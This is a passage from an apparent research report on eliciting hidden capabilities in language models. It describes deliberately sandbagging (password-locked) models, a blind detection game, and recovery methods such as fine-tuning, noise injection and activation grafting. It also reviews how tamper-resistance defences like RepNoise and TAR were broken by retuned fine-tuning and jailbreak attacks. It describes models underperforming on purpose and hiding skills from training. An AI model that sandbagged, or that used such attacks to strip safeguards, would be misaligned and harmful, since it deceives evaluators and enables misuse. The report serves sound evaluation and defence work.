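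Recovery was also incomplete when the demonstrations were often wrong. When a weaker model, Llama-7B, wrote them, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below what they could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem would be serious for any model whose hidden skill exceeds that of the best available human experts, since nobody could write demonstrations good enough to bring it out.

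An evaluator who can recognise correct answers but can't write them can instead use reinforcement learning, letting the model make many attempts and training it to repeat the successful ones. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues generated and graded 32,000 attempts for each model. They recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining errors, but much less on mathematics, where the locked model solved so few problems that there was little to reinforce. The method didn't work at all on a model that produced random text while locked. They also had trouble getting PPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, to work, so an evaluator who had tried only PPO might have blamed the model for a failure caused by her set-up.

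In the second phase of the blind test, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen correct solutions per task, but used only one. Training on these raised Cedar above its password score on every task they trained it on, so they now gave it a 96% probability of sandbagging. They also lowered their estimate for Maple, an honest model, to 49%, just under the limit. But they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises and wrongly lowered their estimate for it to 49% too. They classified two of the five models correctly, one more than before.

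After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one hacking solution, and its score rose by about 35 points. Training on a single correct solution therefore recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. But two models are a small sample for a positive control. A method that succeeds on both could still have a true success rate as low as 22%, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

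Training also improved models that were not sandbagging. Training on one correct solution raised the scores of an honest model called Baobab on graduate-level science questions and of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of reasoning tasks by ten points each. At tic-tac-toe, most of the models rose to nearly 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. The blue team therefore could not tell from a higher score alone that a model had been sandbagging.

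This matters less for certification than it did in the game. If one demonstration raises an honest model's score by ten points, an adversary who can fine-tune the model can get the same gain, so it counts towards C whether or not anything was hidden. An evaluator should ignore the tic-tac-toe scores, though, because the models only had to repeat the demonstration. Oak falls in between. The password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training came from something other than removing the lock. Even with the password, Oak may not have shown its full ability, or the demonstration may have taught it something new.

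Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. For now, they recommend that developers train a model on correct solutions to the evaluation task before relying on a low score, even without proof that the model was sandbagging.

### Solutions to a different task

Evaluators may be reluctant or unable to write correct solutions to dangerous tasks, so they would like to train the model on harmless tasks instead. Greenblatt and colleagues report encouraging results with this approach. Training on solutions from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one locked task often unlocked another, even when their passwords differed. On multiple-choice questions, the benefit varied by subject. Training on a subject that had never been locked helped little.

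In the blind test, whether training a model on one task raised its score on others depended on how selectively it sandbagged. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 at tic-tac-toe. Oak sandbagged only on the hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking score. The blue team cleared Oak partly because that score had not moved after they trained it on reasoning and programming.

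Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models to comply with harmful requests, which had unlocked password-locked models in earlier studies. The training quickly stopped the models from refusing, but none of their scores improved and most fell. They then tried other hyperparameters and still saw no significant improvement. They suggest that the earlier studies succeeded because the training data in those studies was closer to the evaluation tasks.

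An evaluator who trains a model on harmless chemistry and then tests it on dangerous chemistry is therefore assuming that any sandbagging affects both. If the model underperforms only on dangerous chemistry, her search will miss the hidden skill and look just as thorough as a search on a model that lacks it.

### Noise injection and weight pruning

The other main approach is to interfere with the model's internal workings. Noise injection, a method from Tice and colleagues, makes random changes to the weights. Whatever suppresses a skill may be more fragile than the skill itself, so if random damage improves a model's score, the model was probably underperforming. The evaluator needs the weights and a way to grade the answers, but not an honest version of the model. She also needs a lot of computing time, because she has to try several amounts of noise and several random draws of each.

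Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this on Cedar and Oak after the game. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not, so a score of 30% would rise to about 33% and 31% respectively. Even these small gains may be partly luck, since each is the best of several noisy measurements. In models that were simply told in the prompt to do badly, the ratio was typically about two. Noise therefore seems to disrupt prompted sandbagging much more easily than trained sandbagging.

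Weight pruning follows similar reasoning, except that the evaluator removes some of the weights instead of changing them at random. It also requires access to the weights but no honest reference. There is little direct evidence on whether it recovers hidden capabilities. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which switched off selected attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of the text. The experiment left the weights unchanged and switched the heads off only at the last token of the prompt, so it is weak evidence about pruning.

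The method selected attention heads by comparing the model's activity when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. Activity within groups of related heads was less coordinated during sandbagging, and the method switched off the heads that had lost the most coordination. When instructed to answer wrongly, Mistral-24B scored 24% on a broad set of knowledge questions. Its score rose to 53% with the selected heads off, but stayed at about 22% with randomly chosen heads off. Across four models of 20 to 70 billion parameters, the method never lowered accuracy by more than 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly.

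Unlike noise injection, this method needs an honest reference, which is a record of the same model's activity when it answers as well as it can. If the prompt causes the sandbagging, the evaluator can get this reference by changing the instructions. For a password-locked model, the obvious reference is the model with its password, but Niyigaba and colleagues point out that an evaluator who has the password doesn't need this method. They instead used prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply so that it commits to giving the right answer. Prefilling recovers part of the capability by itself.

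The researchers tested several methods on two locked versions of Mistral made by Hofstätter and colleagues, one built from the base model and one from the instruction-tuned version. The table gives accuracy after each method. For the last row, they trained small adjustments to the selected heads instead of switching those heads off.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
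|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise injection | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training adjustments to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

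Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, worse than putting a few examples in the prompt, probably because it had too little data. The paper's main experiments used only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied widely between fine-tuning runs, so a single run might miss a capability that another would recover. Failing to find a capability through fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence unless the evaluator also reports how much data she used and how many times she trained.

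No method did best on all four models. Prefilling scored highest on one of the circuit-broken models, but on the other it scored about the same as guessing on four-option questions. An evaluator who had measured q₁ for prefilling on the first model would have been far too confident about the second, even though both came from the same family and the same researchers.

### Grafting

Testers can easily write off a method too soon, as the results on activation steering show. Steering shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while the model runs. An early workshop version of Hofstätter and colleagues' paper reported that steering recovered hidden capabilities on multiple-choice questions, but the published version reported that it failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) then found a form of steering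 that works.

Ordinary steering and grafting both use the direction in which a model's activity differs between honest and sandbagging runs. Ordinary steering pushes the activity some distance along this direction. Grafting sets the activity's component along it to the value from the honest runs, at a few selected layers. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions without changing the weights. Fine-tuning recovered about as much, while noise injection failed on all eleven models.

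Le and colleagues explain the difference with measurements from one small model. Its activity along this direction was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As they moved the activity from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed at the locked level for more than half the distance and then rose steeply, with the midpoint of the rise at about +31. Setting the activity to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance. A tester who tried only small pushes would have seen almost no improvement and might have given up, although a larger push would have unlocked the model. Abrupt improvements like this one make adaptive searches and extrapolation unreliable.

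Grafting also worked on two of the three password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, with recoveries of 94% and 99%, but it recovered 44% on the third, Gemma-2-9B. It recovered locked code-writing skills in three models that specialise in code, but was less reliable in a general model, where it also made the text less fluent. It failed on circuit-broken models because their later layers disrupt the corrected activity again.

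Editing a model's activity gives a lower bound on what it can do, in the sense used for C, although Le and colleagues describe it as a way to get upper-bound estimates. An evaluator who relied on grafting for Gemma-2-9B would have missed more than half of the hidden performance.

The main practical difficulty is again getting the honest reference. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got it by supplying the password. An evaluator of an unfamiliar model would not have that help, so she should not use their recovery rates for grafting as her q₁. She would have to get honest runs another way, for instance with different instructions or in a setting that doesn't look like a test. She wouldn't need many, since two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging runs were enough to find the direction.

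These runs don't have to involve the dangerous subject. A direction that Le and colleagues found with school-level science questions also recovered withheld knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. But the direction depends on the cause of the sandbagging. It was different in models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and a direction from one type of model didn't work on another. An evaluator therefore can't apply a direction found in password-locked models to a model that underperforms for some other reason.

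### Are locked models easier or harder to unlock than other models?

All these results come from models that researchers deliberately made to underperform. A model that underperformed for its own reasons, or because of an accident of training, might respond quite differently to these methods.

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to think that hidden capabilities are unusually easy to recover from locked models. A lock can be a simple rule that depends on one feature of the prompt, while the natural causes of hidden capabilities may be more complicated. The researchers had also trained the models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to recover than it would normally be. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the locked models were imitating another model's attempts at the task, so they sometimes succeeded, which gave the training something to reinforce.

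Fine-tuning often makes only superficial changes, so a lock added to a finished model might come off easily. To test one version of this worry, the researchers trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start, and compared them with models locked later. The task was to apply a series of simple functions to a few numbers. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. Nobody knows whether the same ratio would hold for a model thousands of times larger.

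Recovering a capability could be much harder if the model was trying to hide it. Taylor and colleagues describe how such a model might perform well whenever it detected that it was in training and sandbag elsewhere, which would leave the training little to correct. Under reinforcement learning, it might avoid successful attempts so consistently that there would be none to reward. The locked models used neither strategy, so the success of fine-tuning on them is little evidence of whether fine-tuning would overcome such resistance.

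But locked models may be unusually hard cases, at least for an evaluator looking for signs of concealment. The red team wanted Cedar to fool the blue team, so Cedar copied the mistakes of a real weaker model and never discussed underperforming. A model that had not learned exactly when and how to underperform might have to work this out in its written reasoning, where an evaluator could read it. It might also have a clearer internal representation of what it was doing, which probes could detect. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetected unless someone had trained them to.

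A practice round before the main game supports this. One of the sandbagging models had learned to underperform from explicit instructions, and it sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three honest models. Crude sandbagging can also show up in the score. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on school-level science questions when prompted to do badly. Guessing would give about 25%, and a model can hardly avoid the right answers so consistently without knowing them.

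Le and colleagues tested grafting on models without a password. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test, and varied the wording so that no particular phrase was the trigger. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden performance in three model families. This suggests that grafting doesn't work only on password-locked models, although the researchers again knew how to get honest answers, here by leaving out the hints of a test.

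The direction of the bias in the comparison therefore depends on the method. Recovery rates from fine-tuning locked models probably overestimate how well fine-tuning would work on a model that resists training. Reading transcripts probably works better on today's models than its measured detection rates suggest, because most of these models have not been trained to sandbag. An evaluator can reduce the problem by using controls that underperform for different reasons and relying on the lowest recovery rate among them. That rate would still be a guess for a model that underperforms for a reason the controls don't cover.

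Many models underperform even when nothing is concealed, because they lack the right tools, a good prompt or enough time. A locked model tests whether a search can unlock a suppressed skill, but not whether the evaluator would have thought to build better software around the model. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise note that their models test only for capabilities that some prompt could reach, and may not indicate what a model could do with tools or much more training. An evaluator whose search succeeds on every locked model could still miss a capability that depends on better software, so she needs separate controls for that.

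## What happened when stronger searches followed failed ones?

Researchers build password-locked models so that others can practise eliciting hidden capabilities. They have also built models with capabilities that they hoped nobody could elicit, searched for a way to elicit them, found none and published the result. In several cases, someone else then searched harder and elicited the capabilities.

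The early examples were image classifiers. A tiny, well-chosen change to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers proposed many defences that stopped the usual methods of finding such changes. Other researchers then studied how each defence worked and broke many of them with new attacks tailored to it, which security researchers call adaptive attacks. Stopping only existing attacks is an easy test, because the designers of a defence know those attacks and can build it to stop them.

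Among language models, the problem is most serious for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so the developer can't filter requests or close accounts. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights. Some train the model to refuse harmful requests, and others try to remove dangerous knowledge from it (unlearning). An adversary can try to undo either safeguard by fine-tuning the model. Researchers who say a safeguard survives fine-tuning are thus claiming, on the evidence of a failed search, that C stays below a threshold.

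### Fifty trials on a miniature model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried to make a model that resists learning one task. In each round, they simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model on the harmful task for a few steps, measured how well it did, and then changed the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well. The harmful task was to identify a person's gender from a professional biography in which every pronoun had been replaced with "they". The model still had to recognise the person's profession.

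They measured success by comparing the model with a blank one, whose weights are random:

advantage = best score after fine-tuning the model − best score after fine-tuning a blank model

Both searches use the same data and budget. If the advantage is zero or less, an adversary gains nothing by starting from the model. This measure partly avoids having to determine whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it, because a blank model has no skill to reveal.

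For each amount of training data, the researchers ran 50 trials with a form of Bayesian optimisation, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers stayed fixed. They repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and samples of data. They also let the imagined adversary tune on the full evaluation set, which favours the attack. The protected model still did only about as well on the harmful task as a blank one. The same search easily broke an older defence, so it was capable of finding a successful attack.

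Fifty random trials would have a 95% chance of including one of the best 5.8% of configurations. The search was respectable but covered only ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-tiny, a miniature language model. Henderson and colleagues left other ways of adapting a model, such as adding small trainable layers, to future work. They also acknowledged that an adversary might get around the defense by resetting part of the network, though the model would lose some of what it had learned. They warned against over-confidence and expected adversaries to overcome some of these techniques.

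Comparing the protected model with a blank one can also be misleading if both get the same search budget. The method deliberately makes ordinary fine-tuning go badly, so good configurations may be rarer for the protected model. It can then score as low as the blank model even when a longer search would recover the knowledge.

### The same attack, run five times

Two defences published in 2024 applied related ideas to much larger models. Domenic Rosati and colleagues developed RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. They fine-tuned a protected 7-billion-parameter model on up to 10,000 harmful examples and reported that it still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR, which combines unlearning with simulated attacks during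 training. They concluded that it was the first method to withstand the red-teaming they considered.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Peter Henderson, who had led the work on self-destructing models, was a co-author. The team tested the models that the designers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack that the designers claimed the models could resist. For TAR, they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

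| What the retest changed | Result for RepNoise | Result for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five runs with different random seeds | At two learning rates, the worst run was almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence | The best run passed 60% in each of three attacks, two of which had originally failed completely |
| Standard training software instead of the designers' own | The model was as vulnerable as one with no defence | Attacks became more reliable and generally stronger |
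| A gentler start to training | Not reported | An attack that had sometimes failed now succeeded consistently |
| A different prompt format, with no training | Not reported | The first released version rose from about 25% to over 45% |

The stronger search in the first row required no new ideas. The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. A hundred runs would have produced a hundred identical failures, but statistically they would have counted as one attempt. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, they found that the published result was one of several possible outcomes.

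The designers' figures for TAR also fell within the range of the five new runs, so their measurements were accurate, but they had missed the upper end of the range. If an attack works one time in five, an evaluator needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work. Only the best run counts towards C. Measurement noise can't explain the difference, because WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions and a score of 25% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

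Qi and colleagues worked out why the original attacks on TAR were so unreliable. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the protected model produced enormous gradients, which determine how far each weight moves. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates were so large that they damaged the model. The defence therefore made training unstable at the start, which an engineer would recognise from the training curve. Their adaptive attack used only routine engineering. They raised the learning rate more slowly at first and lowered it gradually afterwards, and training then went smoothly.

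Fine-tuning on harmless biology text, which TAR had used during training to preserve ordinary knowledge, also largely restored the score. An adversary might therefore not need any dangerous training data.

The original TAR paper already reported a successful attack using LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The attack largely broke the defence, but Qi and colleagues note that the paper did not emphasise this in its security claims. If LoRA is within the adversary's budget, this one result is enough to show that the defence is inadequate, however many other attacks failed.

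The change of prompt format is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning, which brought the model's score close to its level before the defence. In the original test, the software compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format, let it answer freely, and had people or GPT-4o identify its choice. The score rose above 45%. But later work on the same test found that choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a score in the mid-forties doesn't prove that a model knows much biology.

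TAR's designers then released a second version, after finding biology text in training data that was supposed to contain none. The new version no longer improved with the chat format. However, it often gave garbled answers to questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored about 5% on a set of school-level mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the original model. An evaluator who looked only at the test for dangerous capabilities would have mistaken some of this general damage for missing knowledge.

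Qi and colleagues accept that both defences may make attacks harder for some adversaries. They ask designers to state which attacks a defence covers, as a security laboratory does for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred?

Papers on these defences usually report durability as a number of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues describe TAR's claimed resistance as up to 5,000 steps, while the published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* gives the figure as hundreds. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues found that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred when outside teams tested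 them.

In 2025, Zora Che and colleagues compared unlearning methods, which suppress a model's knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, resisted tampering best in that comparison. But it also cites the study as one of many showing that existing safeguards fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer.

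The number of steps measures how long an adversary trains in one configuration, not how many configurations she tries or how good they are. In the TAR retest, the unreliable attack and the reliable one both ran for 1,000 steps on the same data and differed only in how the learning rate changed over time. Extending the unreliable attack to 5,000 steps would have used five times as much compute and might have taught the designer almost nothing new, because longer training does not necessarily repair a model that a failed run has already damaged.

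Designers also keep adjusting a defence until it survives the attacks they have chosen, so the published version is the one that did best against those attacks. This selection can overstate durability, just as picking the best of many noisy trials can overstate a capability. An outside team starts with a fixed defence and can adjust its attack instead. Measured durability is therefore likely to drop somewhat, even if the designers worked carefully and reported everything.

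### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that researchers could test different defences in the same way. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, five of which came with added defences. These 21 had up to 8 billion parameters. Each model faced nine attacks:

- two that fine-tuned it on harmless text, as an ordinary customer might
- two that fine-tuned it on harmful answers, with either all its weights or LoRA
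- one that used harmful answers in French
- three that combined harmful answers with a jailbreak, a style of prompt that gets round refusals
- one that left the weights alone and adjusted the numerical representation of the prompt

The study used Bayesian optimisation to tune eight of the nine attacks, running 40 trials of each attack on each model, or about 6,700 in total. The trials varied the learning rate, number of steps, learning-rate schedule, prompt format and, for LoRA, the number of added weights. The study did not tune the ninth attack, which targets the prompt's representation, because one run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

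They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. From the 40 trials, they picked the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Without this limit, the search can pick a model that complies with every request but does very poorly on the knowledge test. One Qwen model's score on that test fell from 59% to 18% when the search optimized only for harmfulness.

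For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective attack was a jailbreak method, which produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 when it used LoRA. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with.

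These results hold even if the search was incomplete, because the researchers found a successful configuration for every model, and a better search could only raise the scores.

Low scores can reflect weak general ability as well as safety. TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but before any attack it scored only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from answering questions worse in general. The smallest models also had lower harmfulness scores after tampering, although they refused about as often as larger models of the same kind, because their harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

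### One defence and two budgets

Hossain and colleagues also tried to give defences a fair chance by tuning them. Several defence designers had assumed a weaker adversary, so the researchers limited the attack to at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples in only 2% of the data. They searched for the strongest version of this attack on an undefended model, tuned each defence against it, and then tuned the attack again on the defended model.

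The best result came from Booster, a defence that trains a model so that each step of harmful fine-tuning improves it less at the harmful task. On Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster lowered the harmfulness score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full LoRA attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every version of every defence in this experiment.

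The two scores for Booster on Qwen3-8B estimate C at different budgets, so both can be right. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, and checks their data for harmful examples, might care about an adversary limited to 2% harmful examples. The low score would be useful to that company, although 40 trials can't rule out a better attack within the same limits. It wouldn't help a developer who publishes the weights, because nothing would then limit the adversary to 64 steps.

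The reversals in the TAR retest came instead from better searching. The successful attack took about the same resources as the original, and the designers could have found the better configuration within their own budget. When a stronger search overturns a null result, evaluators should therefore ask whether the second team spent more or searched better. If it spent more, the original claim may still hold for adversaries with fewer resources, but if it only searched better, the claim was wrong even for adversaries limited to the first search's budget.

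### What TamperBench left fixed

All the fine-tuning attacks in TamperBench used the AdamW optimiser. Hossain and colleagues tested alternatives on one Llama model, in 70 LoRA trials that could also use plain stochastic gradient descent or Adafactor. The best configurations still used AdamW, and their harmfulness scores were about the same as before, at around 0.63. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 had a larger effect, raising the best scores to around 0.7.

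This is reasonable evidence that AdamW is a good default. But as in the earlier example of two optimisers, a search of this size could easily miss an optimiser that works better over a narrow range of settings.

The benchmark also mainly measures whether models stop refusing requests. A model that refuses to explain something may already be able to explain it, in which case fine-tuning only has to remove the refusal. Hossain and colleagues did not test models whose designers had tried to keep the knowledge out altogether. Their results show how easily safeguards against misuse can be removed, but not how often a search would find a rare or deeply hidden skill.

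Other researchers have questioned the focus on fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested fine-tuning defences against well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The designers had assumed that models would have to learn harmful behaviour through fine-tuning, but the models already contained much of the knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources than retraining requires. A larger sweep of learning rates would not have uncovered these weaknesses, because it would still have tested only fine-tuning.

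### Knowledge that the model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues' approach has held up much longer in their own tests. They removed dangerous material before training so that the model would never learn it. They used a list of 6,178 technical terms to find documents related to biological threats among hundreds of millions of others. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed suspicious documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

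Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess, so the researchers removed 405 that three other language models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers found no overall loss of ability in unrelated subjects among the filtered models.

The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subject. Each run lasted about 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens, with more steps and more distinct examples than any of the related studies they compared. The models remained substantially resistant. The researchers estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best safeguards added after training.

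Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which contains little or nothing about the dangerous subject, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. If training on unrelated text brings back answers about viruses, the knowledge was probably in the model already. When the answers don't return, the knowledge may be missing, but it could also be better hidden.

The search was long but covered only four runs, two that trained all the weights and two that used LoRA, all at the same learning rate and batch size. The researchers also tried mixing in ordinary text, which did not help. If the four runs had been drawn at random from a space of configurations, four failures would show with 95% confidence only that successful configurations made up less than about 53% of the space. The runs were not random draws, so even this weak bound does not strictly apply. In the TAR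 retest, new seeds and a better learning-rate schedule made a large difference, and four runs are too few to show whether the same would happen here.

There is still good reason to expect filtering to last longer than the defences that failed. RepNoise and TAR started with models that had already learned the material, and a small change in training brought much of it back. A filtered model has to learn the material from new data, so an adversary needs the right papers as well as a good training configuration. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data may become the main obstacle. They don't see 10,000 training steps as much of one, since anyone able to run 100 can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

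In further tests, the researchers found ways around the filter. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models each summary along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could use facts in the summaries that they didn't already know. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the summaries, so the researchers combined it with filtering. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with access to the summaries. The researchers had previously tested each attack alone, but not the two together.

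O'Brien and colleagues point out that an adversary who can find the right paper may be able to read it without help, in which case the model adds little. This objection is strongest for questions whose answer is stated in the summary. It is weaker for a long project in which the model has to find and combine information from many papers. These questions did not test that kind of project.

Some results also depended on the question format. Attacks on the model's internal activity worked surprisingly well when the model chose between four answers, but not when the researchers scored each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives. The researchers suspect the attacks taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Something similar may have happened when they trained models on deliberately false biology in the hope of making them more resistant, because scores often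 went up even though false statements should not teach correct facts. An evaluator who relied on the multiple-choice score alone might have concluded that these procedures had recovered dangerous knowledge.

Filtering may also work only for certain kinds of danger. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that the filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can keep out precise facts that appear in few documents, but not general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from many sources. Hacking skill might be closer to a general tendency, since much of it comes from ordinary programming, but their own filtering experiments covered only biology.

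The filtered models were small and less capable than other open models of similar size. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the biology it was allowed to learn. O'Brien and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound and say that different attacks would probably recover more.

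## How much do tools, scaffolds and running time change the result?

A search over training settings covers only a small part of what users can change. Most customers of a commercial model never touch its weights, but they choose the software around it, how long it runs and how often it tries again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways an attacker could improve a hacking agent (a model with a scaffold that lets it act on its own) without outside help. The attacker could run it more often, let each run go on longer, have the model rewrite its own prompt, have it redesign its own scaffold, or train it on its own successes, which is the only one of the five that changes the weights.

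These changes can be cheap. Wei and colleagues limited themselves to eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36. They tested an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. The best method raised the model's success rate from 58% to above 80% by having it read its last failed attempt and rewrite the prompt for the next one. The higher figure counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so part of the gain comes from retrying.

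### Scaffolds and tools

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Each time it acts, the harness sends it a block of text, and that text is its only record of its earlier steps.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without being given instructions. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the same model scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as much text.

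OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found an even larger difference in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results for a newer model in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table shows the score and rounded cost at four of the six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

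| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

An evaluator who tried every reasoning level in only the Standard harness would have reported a best score of 62.7%, at least 37 points below what the model could score for less money. She would also have concluded that reasoning effort matters a great deal, although it hardly matters in the other harness. Varying one setting at a time can therefore mislead evaluators about both the setting's effect and the model's capability.

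ARC Prize reasonably uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. The comparison works only if both scores come from that harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% from a different harness with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

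A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement, so these results can't show whether the gains from better harnesses had levelled off. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness where it could execute code, and the model wrote its own maze solver and a program to predict how patrols would move. Tools like these might matter more on harder games.

Scores on hacking benchmarks have made similar jumps. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, recall that Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory attack. Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, the benchmark Wei and colleagues used, earlier work reported at most 40% for GPT-4o, and a later team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of elicitation.

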